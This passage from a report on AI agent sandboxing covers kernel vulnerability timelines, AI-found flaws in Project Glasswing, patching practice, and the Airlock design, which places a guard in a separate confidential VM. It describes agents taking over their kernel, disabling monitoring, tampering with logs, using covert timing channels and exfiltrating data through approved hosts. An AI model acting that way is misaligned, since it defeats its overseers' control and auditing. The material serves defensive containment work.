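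Przymus and colleagues studied 6,464 kernel CVEs and measured the time from the change that introduced each flaw to its fix. The median was 1,112 days in version 6.12, the newest long-term branch in the study, and 2,677 days in 5.4, the oldest. They conclude that newer kernels get fixes sooner. Part of the gap is probably due to the age of version 5.4, which came out in 2019, so most flaws in it must be at least that old. Andronchik and Lokhmakov report only about 3,500 CVEs for an overlapping period, presumably because they counted differently.

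Severity made almost no difference to how long flaws stayed hidden. The median was 2,115 days for flaws rated critical and 1,562 days for those rated low. This doesn't show that developers ignore dangerous flaws, because they can't fix flaws they don't know about. Because flaws stay hidden this long, many old ones are left for AI to find, including dangerous ones.

For other software, the slow step has moved from finding flaws to fixing them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 6,202 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, by the model's own estimate. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 (62%) at that severity, so the estimate is moderately too high. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious vulnerabilities to maintainers, and 75 of them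 had patches.

The eventual total will be higher than 75, because the projects were still early in the 90 days that Anthropic normally gives them before publishing. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they couldn't keep up. The people who maintain the software outside a sandbox, such as its proxy or container tools, may well have the same problem.

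### Fewer functions and faster updates

Reducing the attack surface protects even against flaws nobody has found yet. Much of the recent surge in flaws is in obscure drivers, so a strict seccomp filter or gVisor avoids a good part of it. The same applies to virtual machines. An agent that only runs tests doesn't need an emulated display or sound card, and each emulated device adds code outside the boundary that the agent can attack.

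The remaining functions need prompt updates. *Browser Security*, by Reis, Barth and Pizano, observed that many people keep using old, vulnerable browsers after a patch is available. Agent sandboxes have the same weakness. Arrakis, for example, installed a version of its virtual machine software that was 471 days old. Delay is more dangerous now because a published fix shows where the flaw was, and a model can study it at once. Severity scores are a poor guide to when to update, because kernel developers deliberately assign none and outside databases rate most kernel flaws nearly the same. It is simpler to install every update for a recent kernel, along with updates for the guest's kernel, the container software and the proxy.

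But updates can't stop an attack on a flaw that only the attacker knows. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic recommends controls that don't depend on any one patch arriving in time, including thorough logs. A log is useful only if the agent can't change it. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) mentions audits that found some agents had switched off monitoring and tampered with logs.

The checks themselves also need to be out of the confined program's reach. Claude Cowork's original design had six main isolation mechanisms. The guest's kernel enforced four of them, so an agent that controlled that kernel could switch them off. The other two were outside that kernel and would have kept working, so Anthropic relied mainly on those.

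### Airlock puts the guard in another machine

Airlock, a research design published in November 2026 by a team from Imperial College London and Microsoft, takes this idea further. It puts the agent and its supervisor in separate confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor and its firmware protect even from the host's operating system. Most sandboxes trust the host's kernel, but Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the agent may have taken over its own kernel and that the host may be helping it.

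The agent's machine has no network card or disk that it can use independently. It has two channels, one for files and one for network connections, and both lead to the supervisor's machine. When the repair agent fetches its missing package (request 3), the connection goes through these steps:

1. A small program beside the agent catches the installer's request and passes it to the supervisor's machine.
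2. The supervisor checks the destination and the HTTP method against the user's policy.
3. It sends a record to an online ledger, which accepts new entries but never changes or deletes old ones, and waits for confirmation.
4. It opens the connection through its own network card and relays the data. If the request needs a password or access key, the supervisor replaces the agent's placeholder with the real one.

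If the agent takes over the program in step 1, or the whole kernel beneath it, the agent can send the supervisor any request. The supervisor still checks each request in the same way, so the agent can't reach an unlisted host (request 4), and it can't read the SSH key (request 2) if the supervisor doesn't share that file.

Airlock depends on the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), a feature of recent Arm processor designs, and on changes to its firmware. No processor with CCA was on sale when Abdollahi and colleagues wrote the paper, so they tested Airlock's functions in an emulator and its speed on a small development board that imitates CCA in software. Their measurements are therefore approximate, and they expect real hardware to be faster. Intel and AMD processors have comparable features, but a version of Airlock for them would need the companies' cooperation.

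| What they measured | Result with Airlock |
|---|---|
| Round trip for a 64-byte message | 12% faster |
| Socket throughput (data sent per second between agent and supervisor) | 51–70% lower |
| Ordinary file reads and writes | At most 14% overhead |
| Small writes forced to disk at once | 35% lower throughput, 2.5 times the delay |
| Twelve agent tasks, start to finish | 7% longer |
| The same tasks with the online ledger | 11% longer |

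The loss of throughput overstates the practical slowdown, because the baseline is a connection between two programs in the same virtual machine. Even Airlock's slowest result, 4.1 gigabits per second, is more than the board's own network port can carry. On the agent tasks, local work took 33% longer, but the agent spent over 70% of its time waiting for the model, so the whole task slowed by only 7%. The ledger adds about a quarter of a second to each new encrypted connection. The 7% is uncertain because each task was run only six times and the agent takes a different path every time. The answers were not checked for correctness.

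The paper reports no attempt by a capable model or a human team to break out of Airlock, so the case for its security rests on argument so far. Airlock's guarantees hold only while the supervisor's machine stays intact. That machine has its own Linux kernel, and Airlock as a whole adds about 12,600 lines of new code, some of it the kind of custom component that failed at Anthropic. The agent can reach the supervisor's machine only through two channels, which makes an attack harder but doesn't rule one out.

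If an agent took over the supervisor's machine, the file and network rules would no longer restrict it, and it could read the real credentials. Earlier entries in the ledger would survive, except perhaps the last few seconds of file accesses, unencrypted web requests and address lookups. Investigators could still see much of what led up to the break-in.

Even when Airlock works as designed, it doesn't fully prevent covert channels, such as signalling to the host through the timing of certain operations, and the host can stop either machine at any time. Airlock also doesn't cover the misuse of services that the policy permits. Sending data to a stranger's account at an approved host (request 5) can still succeed, although the ledger would contain a permanent record of the connection.
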